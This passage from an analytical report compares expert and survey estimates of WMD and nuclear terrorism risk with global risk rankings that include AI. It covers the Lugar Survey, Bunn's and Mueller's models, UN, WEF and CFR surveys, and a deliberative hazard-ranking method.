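| Radiological: terrorist "dirty bomb" affecting "a major portion of a city" | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

None of these questions sets a minimum number of deaths. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, ranks first in every column, and an attack with one could count without killing anyone. The nuclear question covers attacks by governments and terrorists, while the other three cover only terrorists. A biological attack that killed a few dozen people could also count, so the biological answers are weak evidence about engineered pandemics.

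Most of the means are higher than the corresponding medians because a minority gave very high answers. Of the 82 people who answered the five-year nuclear question, 32 put the risk at 5% or less and nine put it at 50% or more. Those nine answers account for at least a third of the 16.4% mean. The choice of average also changes the ten-year ranking, in which a chemical attack is slightly more likely than a nuclear one by the mean but less likely by the median.

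Some of the high answers may not have been real estimates. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noticed that about 16% of the answers to the ten-year nuclear question fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighbouring bands. They suspect that many people wrote 50%, which can be a way of saying "I don't know".

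Lugar called a biological attack "slightly more likely" than a nuclear one, but Booker and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. Only the higher risk of a radiological attack was. They also reconstructed approximate individual answers from the published charts and found that the type of weapon and the time horizon together explained only 8% of the variation. The rest came from differences among the respondents that can't be explained from the published results. A different group of specialists could therefore have produced a different ranking.

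Respondents agreed more about who would carry out a nuclear attack. Sixty-seven of the 85 (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than a government to be responsible if one happened within ten years. Most expected terrorists to get a weapon or the material for one on the black market. Only eight of 83 chose a deliberate transfer by a state as the most likely route.

### The combined figures

Lugar also wrote that the risk of at least one WMD attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He warned against compounding the four answers to get a combined risk, because the dangers are not independent, but he did not explain where his own figures came from. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. Compounding the medians does come close:

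Five years: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

Ten years: 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%

The published figures may therefore be rounded results of the calculation that Lugar advised against. If the attacks are not assumed to be independent, the medians give only a range for the combined risk. If the other attacks happened only in periods that also included a dirty bomb attack, the combined risk would equal the radiological figure, 25% over five years and 40% over ten. If no two kinds of attack happened in the same period, the risks would add up to 60% over five years and 95% over ten.

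Many people who quoted the survey left out such cautions. An appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists examples from 2005 onwards. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline giving a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although the figure covered all four kinds of attack. One academic paper applied the 29.2% to a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world.

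### What had happened by 2015

Booker and colleagues count no attacks of the four kinds since 2005. The chemical question is the least clear-cut, because "major" and "numerous" have no fixed meaning. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to a series of truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and other governments blamed the Syrian state, so if they are right, the attack falls outside a question about terrorists. A decade without a nuclear attack is only weak evidence against the median forecast of 20%, because that forecast implied an 80% chance of no attack.

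The survey's forecasts of proliferation were less accurate. The median respondent expected two new nuclear-armed states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. By 2025, the only state that could count as new was North Korea, which first tested a weapon in October 2006. Most of the specialists agreed on the ten-year forecast but were wrong. Of 77 respondents, 60 predicted between two and five new states, and only eight predicted fewer than two.

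Carl Bialik, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, since greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar had an interest too, because he had co-founded the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons, and his report cited the answers as support for such work. These motives are a reason to look for estimates whose reasoning readers can see, though they don't show that these estimates were too high.

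### Bunn's calculation of nuclear terrorism

In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras collected individual estimates of the risk that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb. The physicist Richard Garwin put it at 10–20% a year for an American or European city, which compounds to between 65% and 89% over a decade. Former US defence secretary William Perry put the risk at 50% over ten years, and the nuclear analyst David Albright put it at less than 1%. Scouras noticed that intuitive estimates tended to be near either 1% or 50%, and took this as a sign that intuition on the question is coarse.

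Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, broke the problem into parts. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two groups in the world were both willing and able to try, and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group could then follow one of four routes:

| Route to a bomb or its material | Chance of choosing it | Chance of success | Product |
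|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

Bunn gave a group that succeeded a 40% chance of turning what it had into a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and exploding it. The rest is multiplication and compounding:

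Chance of success per attempt: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6%

Chance of an attack per year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 29%

The result equals the Lugar Survey's ten-year mean, but Bunn noted that this was a coincidence, so the match is not evidence for either figure. The survey's figure also included attacks by governments.

Bunn called his inputs "one plausible estimate", and some have more evidence behind them than others. He counted three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material over fifteen years, which works out at 10–20% per year for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be 11–21%.

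The estimated chances of success are harder to support. The International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a site to steal such material or arranging a successful insider theft. He also found no black-market case that came close to a sale to a real buyer.

Bunn also used the model to compare policies. He calculated that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%, and that a modestly successful counterterrorism campaign could cut it to 9.4%. The second figure is too low because the calculation uses the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the probability per attempt, 5.6%. With that corrected, his assumptions of a fifth fewer groups and a 40% lower chance of success for those that remain give a risk of about 15%, almost the same as for better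 site security.

### Mueller's chain of hurdles

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a very different answer. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, Mueller (2008) wrote that terrorists attempting a nuclear attack would face a long series of independent barriers, including getting highly enriched uranium, recruiting scientists and keeping the project secret. Kwok explains that Mueller drew on work by security analyst Michael Levi, who identified 20 steps and found that failure at any one of them would end the attempt.

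If a group has the same chance *q* of succeeding at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of completing them all is *q*^20. That is about 1 in 1.05 million if *q* is one in two, and about 1 in 3.5 billion if *q* is one in three. These results are close to two figures that other writers attribute to Mueller. Scouras lists Mueller's estimate as less than 1 in 1,000,000 per attempt, while Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite him for one in three billion.

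A fair comparison with Bunn needs the same number of attempts. The next table uses Bunn's rate of six per decade.

| Chance at each of 20 steps | Success per attempt | At least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 210 |
| 87% | 6% | 32% |
| 90% | 12% | 54% |

Bunn's result would thus require about an 87% chance of success at every step. The number of attempts matters much less, since counting only the known attempts lowers Bunn's estimate by a factor of less than three. If each step had a 50% chance of success, terrorists would need to make about 360,000 attempts in a decade for the risk to reach 29%.

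The assumption of independence matters far more. Steps are independent if success at one does not change the odds at the next, but a group that has bought uranium and recruited physicists without getting caught is probably more competent than most. Suppose that one group in ten is highly capable, with a 90% chance of success at each step, and that the others have about a 46% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all 20 steps is about 1.2%. That is more than 12,000 times Mueller's figure for even odds, and nearly all of the risk comes from the highly capable groups.

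The result is also lower because the calculation treats any failure as final. If a group with a 50% chance at each step could retry each failed step once, its chance per step would rise to 75%, and its chance of completing the chain would rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 315. Some mistakes, such as approaching an undercover police officer, would allow no second try.

Bunn's model has the opposite weakness, because a few broad stages can hide many obstacles. His 40% for making a bomb covers finding the right people, working in secret and building a device that explodes. If that stage contained ten separate hurdles, a group would need a 91% chance of clearing each one to reach 40% overall. Bunn cited a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group with a modest machine shop and no classified documents might be able to build a bomb once it had the material. According to Kwok's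 summary, Mueller replies that terrorist groups have shown little desire to acquire nuclear weapons and have made even less progress towards doing so. In a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), a friend of Bunn's called the calculation plausible but said he would have put the probability ten times lower because the material is so hard to get.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, since published figures differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. Part of that range arises because they treat all the estimates as annual probabilities, although Scouras lists Mueller's as a probability per attempt and Bunn cites the highest ones as covering a decade. Even on a common basis, Bunn's 29% is about 50,000 times the result for 20 steps that each have even odds of success. Downes and Hobbs would use such models to find out where experts disagree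 and what to study next. The comparison above is most useful for the same purpose, because it shows that research on whether capable groups exist, and on how far skill at one step carries over to others, would narrow the gap more than a better count of past attempts.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Their study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, came from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk. A terrorist with one nuclear bomb might destroy the centre of a city, but would be unlikely to kill that many people.

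| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 specialists directly and advertised through professional networks, so people with a strong interest in forecasting may have been more likely to take part. Participants explained their answers in writing, which makes their reasoning easier to examine than in the Lugar Survey. The two questionnaires ran between March and August 2024, and the median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on them. Worried participants pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and the decline of arms control. Others stressed that deterrence had held since 1945 and that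 killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities.

The study also allows a partial test of Bialik's charge that experts exaggerate the dangers they work on. Participants estimated the probability that each of several rivalries would be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened. Experts who had chosen to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% among the other experts. The differences for Russia and NATO and for China and the United States were in the same direction but not statistically significant, and there was no difference for India and Pakistan. If specialists inflate the importance of their own region, the effect here is small, but the test cannot show whether the whole field overstates nuclear risk.

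The experts in 2024 gave much lower odds of a nuclear attack in the near future than Lugar's respondents had. Their median was 1% for a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, before 2030, and 1.3% for a launch based on a false belief of being under attack. Lugar's group had given 10% for a nuclear attack within five years. The comparison is rough because the 2024 definition of a deliberate detonation referred to an attacking nation and might not cover terrorists. But the 2024 experts also gave only a 1% chance that any non-state actor would acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030.

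The experts considered war between states the more pressing catastrophic risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and said an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people was less likely, at 5%, but would triple that risk. A non-state actor with a nuclear weapon would double it. Most participants did not think a terrorist attack in India blamed on Pakistan would raise it.

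Experts do not always give a lower probability when the death threshold is higher. Williams and colleagues describe a 2015 poll in which 50 national security specialists judged the chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, which killed roughly 80 million people. They report the median as 5% in one place and 6.8% in another. Either figure is at least as high as the 2024 experts' median for a threshold one eighth as large. The panels and the periods differed, but the result suggests that experts who give a figure such as 5% may be expressing general concern more than judging the chance of a particular death toll.

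Participants also estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk. The cuts in the table are relative, so a 25% cut would lower a 5% risk to 3.75%.

| Policy | Experts: median cut | Superforecasters: median cut |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% |
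| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems by five major powers, with a moratorium on high-risk models | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop production of material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Supporters of the communications network cited the Cuban missile crisis to show why leaders need to reach one another quickly. Sceptics replied that some governments have left existing hotlines unanswered. The proposal to end the president's sole authority divided people most. 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would raise the risk by slowing decisions or weakening deterrence. The median expert gave the network a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% if a non-profit had $500 million to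 spend on making it happen.

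## Surveys that put AI, terrorism and weapons in one list

The nuclear specialists judged one group of related dangers. Other organisations ask people to rate every entry in a long list, including AI, weapons and war, on the same scale. Differences between the ratings therefore can't come from using different panels or answer formats. But none of these organisations sets a minimum death toll, so an entry can cover anything from lost jobs to mass killing.

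### The United Nations survey

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the United Nations' first *Global Risk Report* (2024), which ranks 28 risks. It is based on a survey of 1,111 people in 136 countries, conducted between February and May 2024. About 39% were risk experts, including academics, and 35% came from civil society organisations. Most of the others worked for companies, governments or the UN. Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be, and the UN combined the two ratings into an "importance" score.

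Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions, such as UN agencies, could identify a risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage. The last four columns of the table show these ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all able) to 7 (very able).

| Entry | Importance (rank of 28) | Identify | Reduce | Mitigate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
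| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 (18th) | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

WMD, AI and non-state actors scored almost the same for importance. Inaction on climate change scored highest, at 37.2, and space-based events, such as solar flares and asteroid impacts, scored lowest, at 23.4.

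Ratings for AI and WMD differ more on preparedness. Respondents thought institutions were better at foreseeing a WMD threat than an AI threat, but worse at limiting the damage. They gave non-state actors the third-lowest preparedness score of all 28 risks. Each person rated preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks, so each figure comes from about 200 people at most.

The definitions make the near-tie in importance hard to interpret. The UN defines the AI entry as adverse effects of progress in AI and related technologies, and its examples are inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. A respondent could therefore give AI a high score without believing that it might kill anyone. The WMD entry lists types of weapon but no event, so respondents had to decide whether to judge the weapons' existence, spread or use. "Proliferation" in the last entry refers to the growth of armed and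 criminal groups, including terrorists, not the spread of weapons.

The order also depends on where respondents live. AI was among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. AI and WMD were both in the top ten in North Africa and Western Asia, and non-state actors were in the top ten in Sub-Saharan Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean. Respondents from Europe and North America, who made up 46% of the total, had none of the three in their top ten. The scores are so close that a different regional mix could easily have changed the order.

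### Does a gap of 0.1 mean anything?

The UN says importance combines likelihood and severity, each rated from 1 to 7, but gives no formula. The two ratings appear to be multiplied, because a score such as 31 is above their highest possible sum (14) but below their highest possible product (49). A score of 31 would then correspond to an average of about 5.57 on each scale.

At that level, a difference of 0.018 points in the average likelihood rating produces a gap of 0.1 in importance. Twenty of the 1,111 respondents could have closed the gap between WMD and AI by rating AI one point higher on likelihood.

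The UN reports no margins of error. If individual importance scores for a risk have a standard deviation of 10, and one person's scores for two risks have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin for the difference between two risks is roughly 0.6 points. WMD would then be statistically tied with the entries ranked 14th, 15th, 17th, 18th and 19th. The gap of 6.2 points between AI and climate inaction is far too large to be sampling noise. The 0.6 margin is optimistic because it treats the respondents as a random sample of some larger group.

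The method of averaging could also change the ranking. Suppose half the respondents rate a risk 7 for both likelihood and severity, and the other half rate it 3 for both. Multiplying each person's ratings and then averaging gives 29. Averaging first and then multiplying gives 25, the same as for a risk that everyone rates 5 and 5. The first method gives a higher score when some people rate both likelihood and severity high and others rate both low. Opinion on AI may well divide in this way, and a much smaller difference than the one in this example would be enough to reverse the order of AI and WMD.

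### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Such ratings are ordinal, meaning a 6 is more than a 5 but nobody has established how much more. The UN nevertheless treated them as continuous measurements. Multiplying them assumes that neighbouring numbers are always equally far apart, and the ranking can depend on that assumption.

A danger with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 5 has an importance score of 25, while one with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 6 scores 24. If likelihood ratings are proportional to probability and each step in severity stands for ten times as many deaths, the second danger has eight times the expected deaths of the first, despite its lower score.

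Multiplying likelihood by impact works worst for unlikely disasters. An "extremely unlikely" event with an "extremely severe" impact scores 7 (1 × 7), the same as an "extremely likely" event with "no impact at all" (7 × 1). The lowest likelihood rating also covers both a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-billion chance. Many disagreements about nuclear terrorism and extinction from AI are about probabilities in that range, so they cannot show up in an importance score.

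### What changed between 2024 and 2026

For the second edition, the UN collected about 1,300 responses between 19 February and 24 April 2026. According to the UN's summary, concern about AI and frontier technologies "rose sharply", while the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk. The near-tie of 2024 may be out of date. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported that AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness. In the 2024 results, it ranked 21st.

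Large-scale war rose 16 places, more than any other risk, in a separate ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to materialise. Some 36% expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years. A UN News Service story, republished by allAfrica as *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), presented this rise as a first place and said that war "tops their list of fears", but climate inaction still ranked first by importance.

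### The World Economic Forum and the time horizon

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, has run a similar survey for two decades. In August and September 2025 it asked business leaders, academics, officials and others about 33 risks. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks them by severity over two years and over ten. Respondents rated the "likely impact" of each risk from 1 to 7 but did not rate its likelihood separately, and the Forum took a simple average of the ratings. In another question, respondents picked the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

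| Entry | Chosen as likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5th | 12th |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27th | 22nd |

AI rises 25 places between the two horizons, the largest climb of any risk. Its severity score also had one of the largest increases, and respondents expected almost all the other risks to get worse too, so AI did not climb just because other risks became less worrying. Like the earlier forecasts to 2100, this result suggests that people who worry about AI are thinking mostly about future systems.

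The order of AI and weapons also depends on the question. Weapons rank slightly above AI by average severity over two years, but when people chose the most likely crisis of 2026, four times as many chose AI as weapons. These results are compatible because the 4% who chose AI are about 50 people. That is enough to put AI eighth in a count of first choices, but 50 high ratings would hardly change an average of more than a thousand ratings. In addition, one question is about likelihood and the other is about impact.

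The Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may consider the danger distant, or they may see AI as part of other risks on the list, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the ranking understates concern about AI. Misinformation received 7% of the choices for 2026, AI 4% and cyber insecurity 3%. Combined into one entry, they would have received 14%, the same as armed conflict in second place, although misinformation and cyberattacks can also happen without AI.

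Terrorism has no rank of its own in this list. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) explains that the Forum removed the separate entry in 2024 and added terrorism to the definition of "state-based armed conflict", along with civil wars, proxy wars and coups. That entry's fifth place over two years cannot show how worried respondents are about terrorists, because they might have had only wars between governments in mind.

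Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear dangers tenth over a ten-year horizon, ten places higher than the full sample did. Only 139 respondents were in that age group, so this result is less certain than the overall ranking.

### The Council on Foreign Relations and its matrix

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, ranks possible conflicts by their danger to the United States over the next twelve months. For the *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), its staff collected suggestions through social media and narrowed them to 30 specific events. In November 2025 they sent the list to about 15,000 officials, academics and foreign policy experts, of whom around 620 (4%) replied.

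Each respondent rated the likelihood and impact of events as high, moderate or low. The Council placed the events on a risk matrix and grouped its squares into three tiers of priority. "Moderate" likelihood means an even chance of happening in 2026. "High" impact means a direct threat to the US homeland, a treaty ally or a vital interest. "Low" impact means the event would affect a country of limited strategic importance, even if the humanitarian consequences would be severe.

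| Tier | Likelihood | Impact | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Moderate | High | AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure; armed confrontation after new North Korean nuclear tests; war between Iran and Israel, caused partly by Iran's efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme |
| II | Moderate | Moderate | More attacks by Al-Shabaab and Islamic State in Somalia; resurgence of Islamic State in Syria; war between India and Pakistan linked to terrorism in Kashmir |
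| III | Moderate | Low | Worsening Islamist terrorism in north-eastern Nigeria; growing insurgencies in the Sahel |

The AI-enabled cyberattack is in the top tier with the two nuclear crises, above every event that mentions terrorism. All the events in the table are in the same band for likelihood, so the terrorist threats rank lower only because they would affect the United States less. None of the 30 entries describes a large terrorist attack on US soil by a foreign group, although the cyberattack could come from "a state or nonstate entity". The result compares one attack on the United States with several conflicts abroad, so it cannot show that experts fear AI more than terrorism in general.

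The matrix has some of the same weaknesses as the UN's importance score. Its "low" likelihood band ranges from improbable to highly unlikely events. A nuclear terrorist attack with a 1% chance would probably count as low likelihood and high impact, which would put it in Tier II, in the same square as US military strikes in Mexico and a clash in the South China Sea. The matrix also has no level above "high" impact, so a damaging cyberattack and a nuclear war would get the same impact rating.

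The likelihood ratings look too high if readers take the definitions literally. Respondents placed 28 of the 30 events in the moderate or high band. If each event had at least an even chance, as the definitions imply, we would expect at least 14 to occur in 2026. Many respondents probably used "moderate" to mean a serious possibility.

Stares writes that the survey is not designed to evaluate broad trends such as technological developments, which are too hard to judge over a year. The list therefore leaves out loss of control over AI, and includes AI only as a tool for one kind of attack.

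### AXA and the Atlantic Council

The French insurer AXA publishes an annual survey of emerging risks with the polling company Ipsos. Respondents judge the risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years (Claims Journal, 2024). In 2025, 3,600 experts in 57 countries ranked "AI and big data" fourth and terrorism outside the top ten (Atlas Magazine, 2025). A year later, AI overtook climate change to become the experts' top concern (Ipsos, *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, 2026).

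AXA groups terrorism with "new security threats" as a single risk. In AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 251 British experts ranked this risk eighth, three places below AI, while 1,000 members of the British public ranked it third. The two groups may disagree about terrorism, or they may have had different threats in mind because the label is broad.

The experts may have ranked AI first without expecting a catastrophe. Rosanes (2026), in *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*, connected the result with companies asking whether their insurance covers losses from generative AI, a commercial problem with no obvious link to mass death. Only 9% of the experts who named AI as a top risk thought authorities were well prepared for it. AI also ranked low for preparedness in the UN survey, although the two questions concern different institutions.

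For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries what they expected to happen. The survey ran in November and December 2025. About half the respondents were US citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. About 85% expected at least one more country or territory to get nuclear weapons within ten years, and more than 40% expected another world war. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 58% expected artificial general intelligence by 2036, and 56% thought AI's overall impact would be positive.

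These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought a new nuclear power had a 60% chance of emerging, all of them could answer yes, and the result would be 100%. The 85% also calls for caution because most of Lugar's specialists overestimated how many states would get nuclear weapons.

A list of dangers leaves out benefits, which matter more in judging AI than terrorism because AI could do great harm and still bring larger benefits. Someone who expects both could put "adverse outcomes of AI" near the top of the Forum's list and also tell the Atlantic Council that AI's impact will be positive. A high rank for AI is therefore weak evidence that the respondent wants to slow its development.

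### Rating dangers outside one's field

Few people know enough about pandemics, debt crises, nuclear weapons and AI to judge all four. The UN chose respondents for their professional experience with risk, but told them in its questionnaire that "no specialized knowledge of any specific risk issue is required". It asked them to rate the timing, likelihood and severity of all 28 risks, a total of 84 ratings, before the more detailed questions. The whole questionnaire was supposed to take about 25 minutes.

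Respondents could answer "don't know", which should have removed some guesses. But if people used that option more often for AI than for war, the two averages come from somewhat different groups. The UN also asked respondents for their areas of expertise, including technology, medicine and defence, but published no separate rankings by expertise. Such rankings would show whether people with relevant knowledge also put AI and WMD almost level.

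A general group might be at least as accurate as specialists, many of whom were poorly calibrated in the studies of expert panels. But people with no special knowledge of a danger probably rely more on recent coverage than specialists do, so their rankings would follow public attention.

The decline in concern about disease fits that pattern. The UN notes that attention had shifted six years after the COVID-19 pandemic. The danger of a new pandemic may also have changed between 2024 and 2026, but the survey provides no evidence that it fell.

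### Priorities instead of probabilities

The organisers reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they do not claim to measure the true size of the risks. The preface to the World Economic Forum's 2026 report says that it "does not offer predictions". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) quotes a similar statement from the UN's second edition: "The rankings in this report measure perceptions of risk". In its first edition, the UN argued that perceptions matter because they affect which actions governments and others will support. A government that wants a treaty on AI needs to know whether other governments consider the problem urgent, even if nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster.

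On this view, a rating of 6 for AI shows how concerned respondents are, so the lack of a death threshold matters less. The surveys can also track changes in concern if the wording and the mix of respondents stay similar. AXA's experts moved AI from fourth to first in one year, and the UN found a sharp rise in concern over two years. Forecasting tournaments are better suited to estimating the danger itself.

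The defence fits some of the questions better than others. The UN asked how likely each risk was to harm humanity by 2050, which is a question about the world, and it described the top entries as those respondents considered most likely and most severe. It also asked about priorities directly, by having respondents choose the five risks that multilateral institutions should address first, with five points for the first choice and one for the fifth. Ranking the risks by these points, instead of by the importance scores used in the UN's main ranking, would have avoided the multiplication problem and come closer to measuring what defenders of these surveys say they measure.

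## How governments and risk analysts compare unlike hazards

Most respondents to the surveys in the previous section rated a long list of dangers with little information about each. Some risk analysts instead give participants the same facts and time to discuss them before asking for a ranking. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one such procedure, the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, for environmental policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

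*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons why people disagree about risks: they define a danger differently, they have wrong or incomplete facts about it, or they care about different kinds of harm. The method gives people shared definitions and facts, which should remove the first two kinds of disagreement and leave a ranking that reflects their values.

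### How the method works

Analysts begin by choosing the hazards, usually six to 14, because people lose track of a longer list. Lundberg and Willis (2015) chose ten natural disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks for *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Analysts next choose attributes, the features they will use to describe every hazard. Lundberg and Willis found 41 in earlier research and kept 17. Some measure harm, such as deaths, economic losses, environmental damage and disruption of government. Others affect how worrying a danger seems, such as whether people can control their exposure and how uncertain the estimates are. Deaths appear twice, as a yearly average and as the most that a single event could cause. A hazard that kills ten people every year and one that kills a thousand once a century have the same average,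 but many people would not consider them equally bad.

The analysts then write a summary sheet of about four pages for each hazard, in a standard layout that opens with a table of the attributes. Lundberg and Willis took estimates from 137 documents. They rounded numbers to one significant digit, gave low and high bounds, and used levels such as "moderate" where they could not defend a number. Outside specialists checked each sheet.

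The ranking takes a group five or six hours. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone, then ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers use the attribute ranking to calculate the hazard ranking it implies. Participants compare the two hazard rankings and revise their own. The group then discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, each participant makes a private ranking, which may differ from the group's.

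### A test on ten hazards

Lundberg and Willis tried the method on 26 members of the public in three workshops in late 2012, one in Pittsburgh and two in the Los Angeles area. The participants were not a representative sample. The table combines the estimates from the summary sheets, all for the United States, with average ranks from RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*. A lower rank means greater concern. The last column comes from a separate national survey.

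| Hazard | Average deaths per year | Most deaths in one event | Average rank, workshops | Average rank, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000–2 million | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 40 | 2,000–4,000 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 100 | 5,000–20,000 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornado | 40 | 300–700 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000–800,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 10 | 200–2,000 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
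| Toxic industrial chemical accident | 8 | 3,000–20,000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 1 | 200 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 20 | 3,000–20,000 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 0 | 0–10 | 9.2 | 5.0 |

In the workshops, participants ranked the four natural hazards highest, above every terrorist attack. The order mostly follows average deaths, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical orders). But participants must have weighed other harms too. Apart from influenza, the natural hazards kill about 180 people a year on these estimates, fewer than the 230 for the four terrorist hazards. Participants still ranked hurricanes and earthquakes above a nuclear detonation, and oil spills above anthrax.

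Agreement increased in all three groups. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh, and from 0.15 to 0.54 and from 0.44 to 0.54 in the Los Angeles groups, though the last increase was not statistically significant. Participants may have learned from the sheets and from one another, or given in to the group. Their final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own first rankings, with regression weights of 0.66 and 0.36. Participants gave the discussions an average of 5.2 out of 6 for openness to different views.

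Participants disagreed about a nuclear detonation more than about most of the other hazards. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. Some participants thought it unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others expected weapons to keep advancing until somebody did. They could not settle the argument using the summary sheet, because its probability estimate was itself largely expert opinion.

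That estimate greatly affects how large the hazard appears. If a bomb killed 100,000 people, an average of 200 deaths a year would correspond to one detonation every 500 years, or a 2% chance per decade. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism gave a 29% chance per decade worldwide. If all of that risk fell on the United States, the same calculation would give about 3,400 deaths a year, close to the figure for influenza. Participants shown that number might well have ranked the hazard higher.

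### Comparison with a national survey

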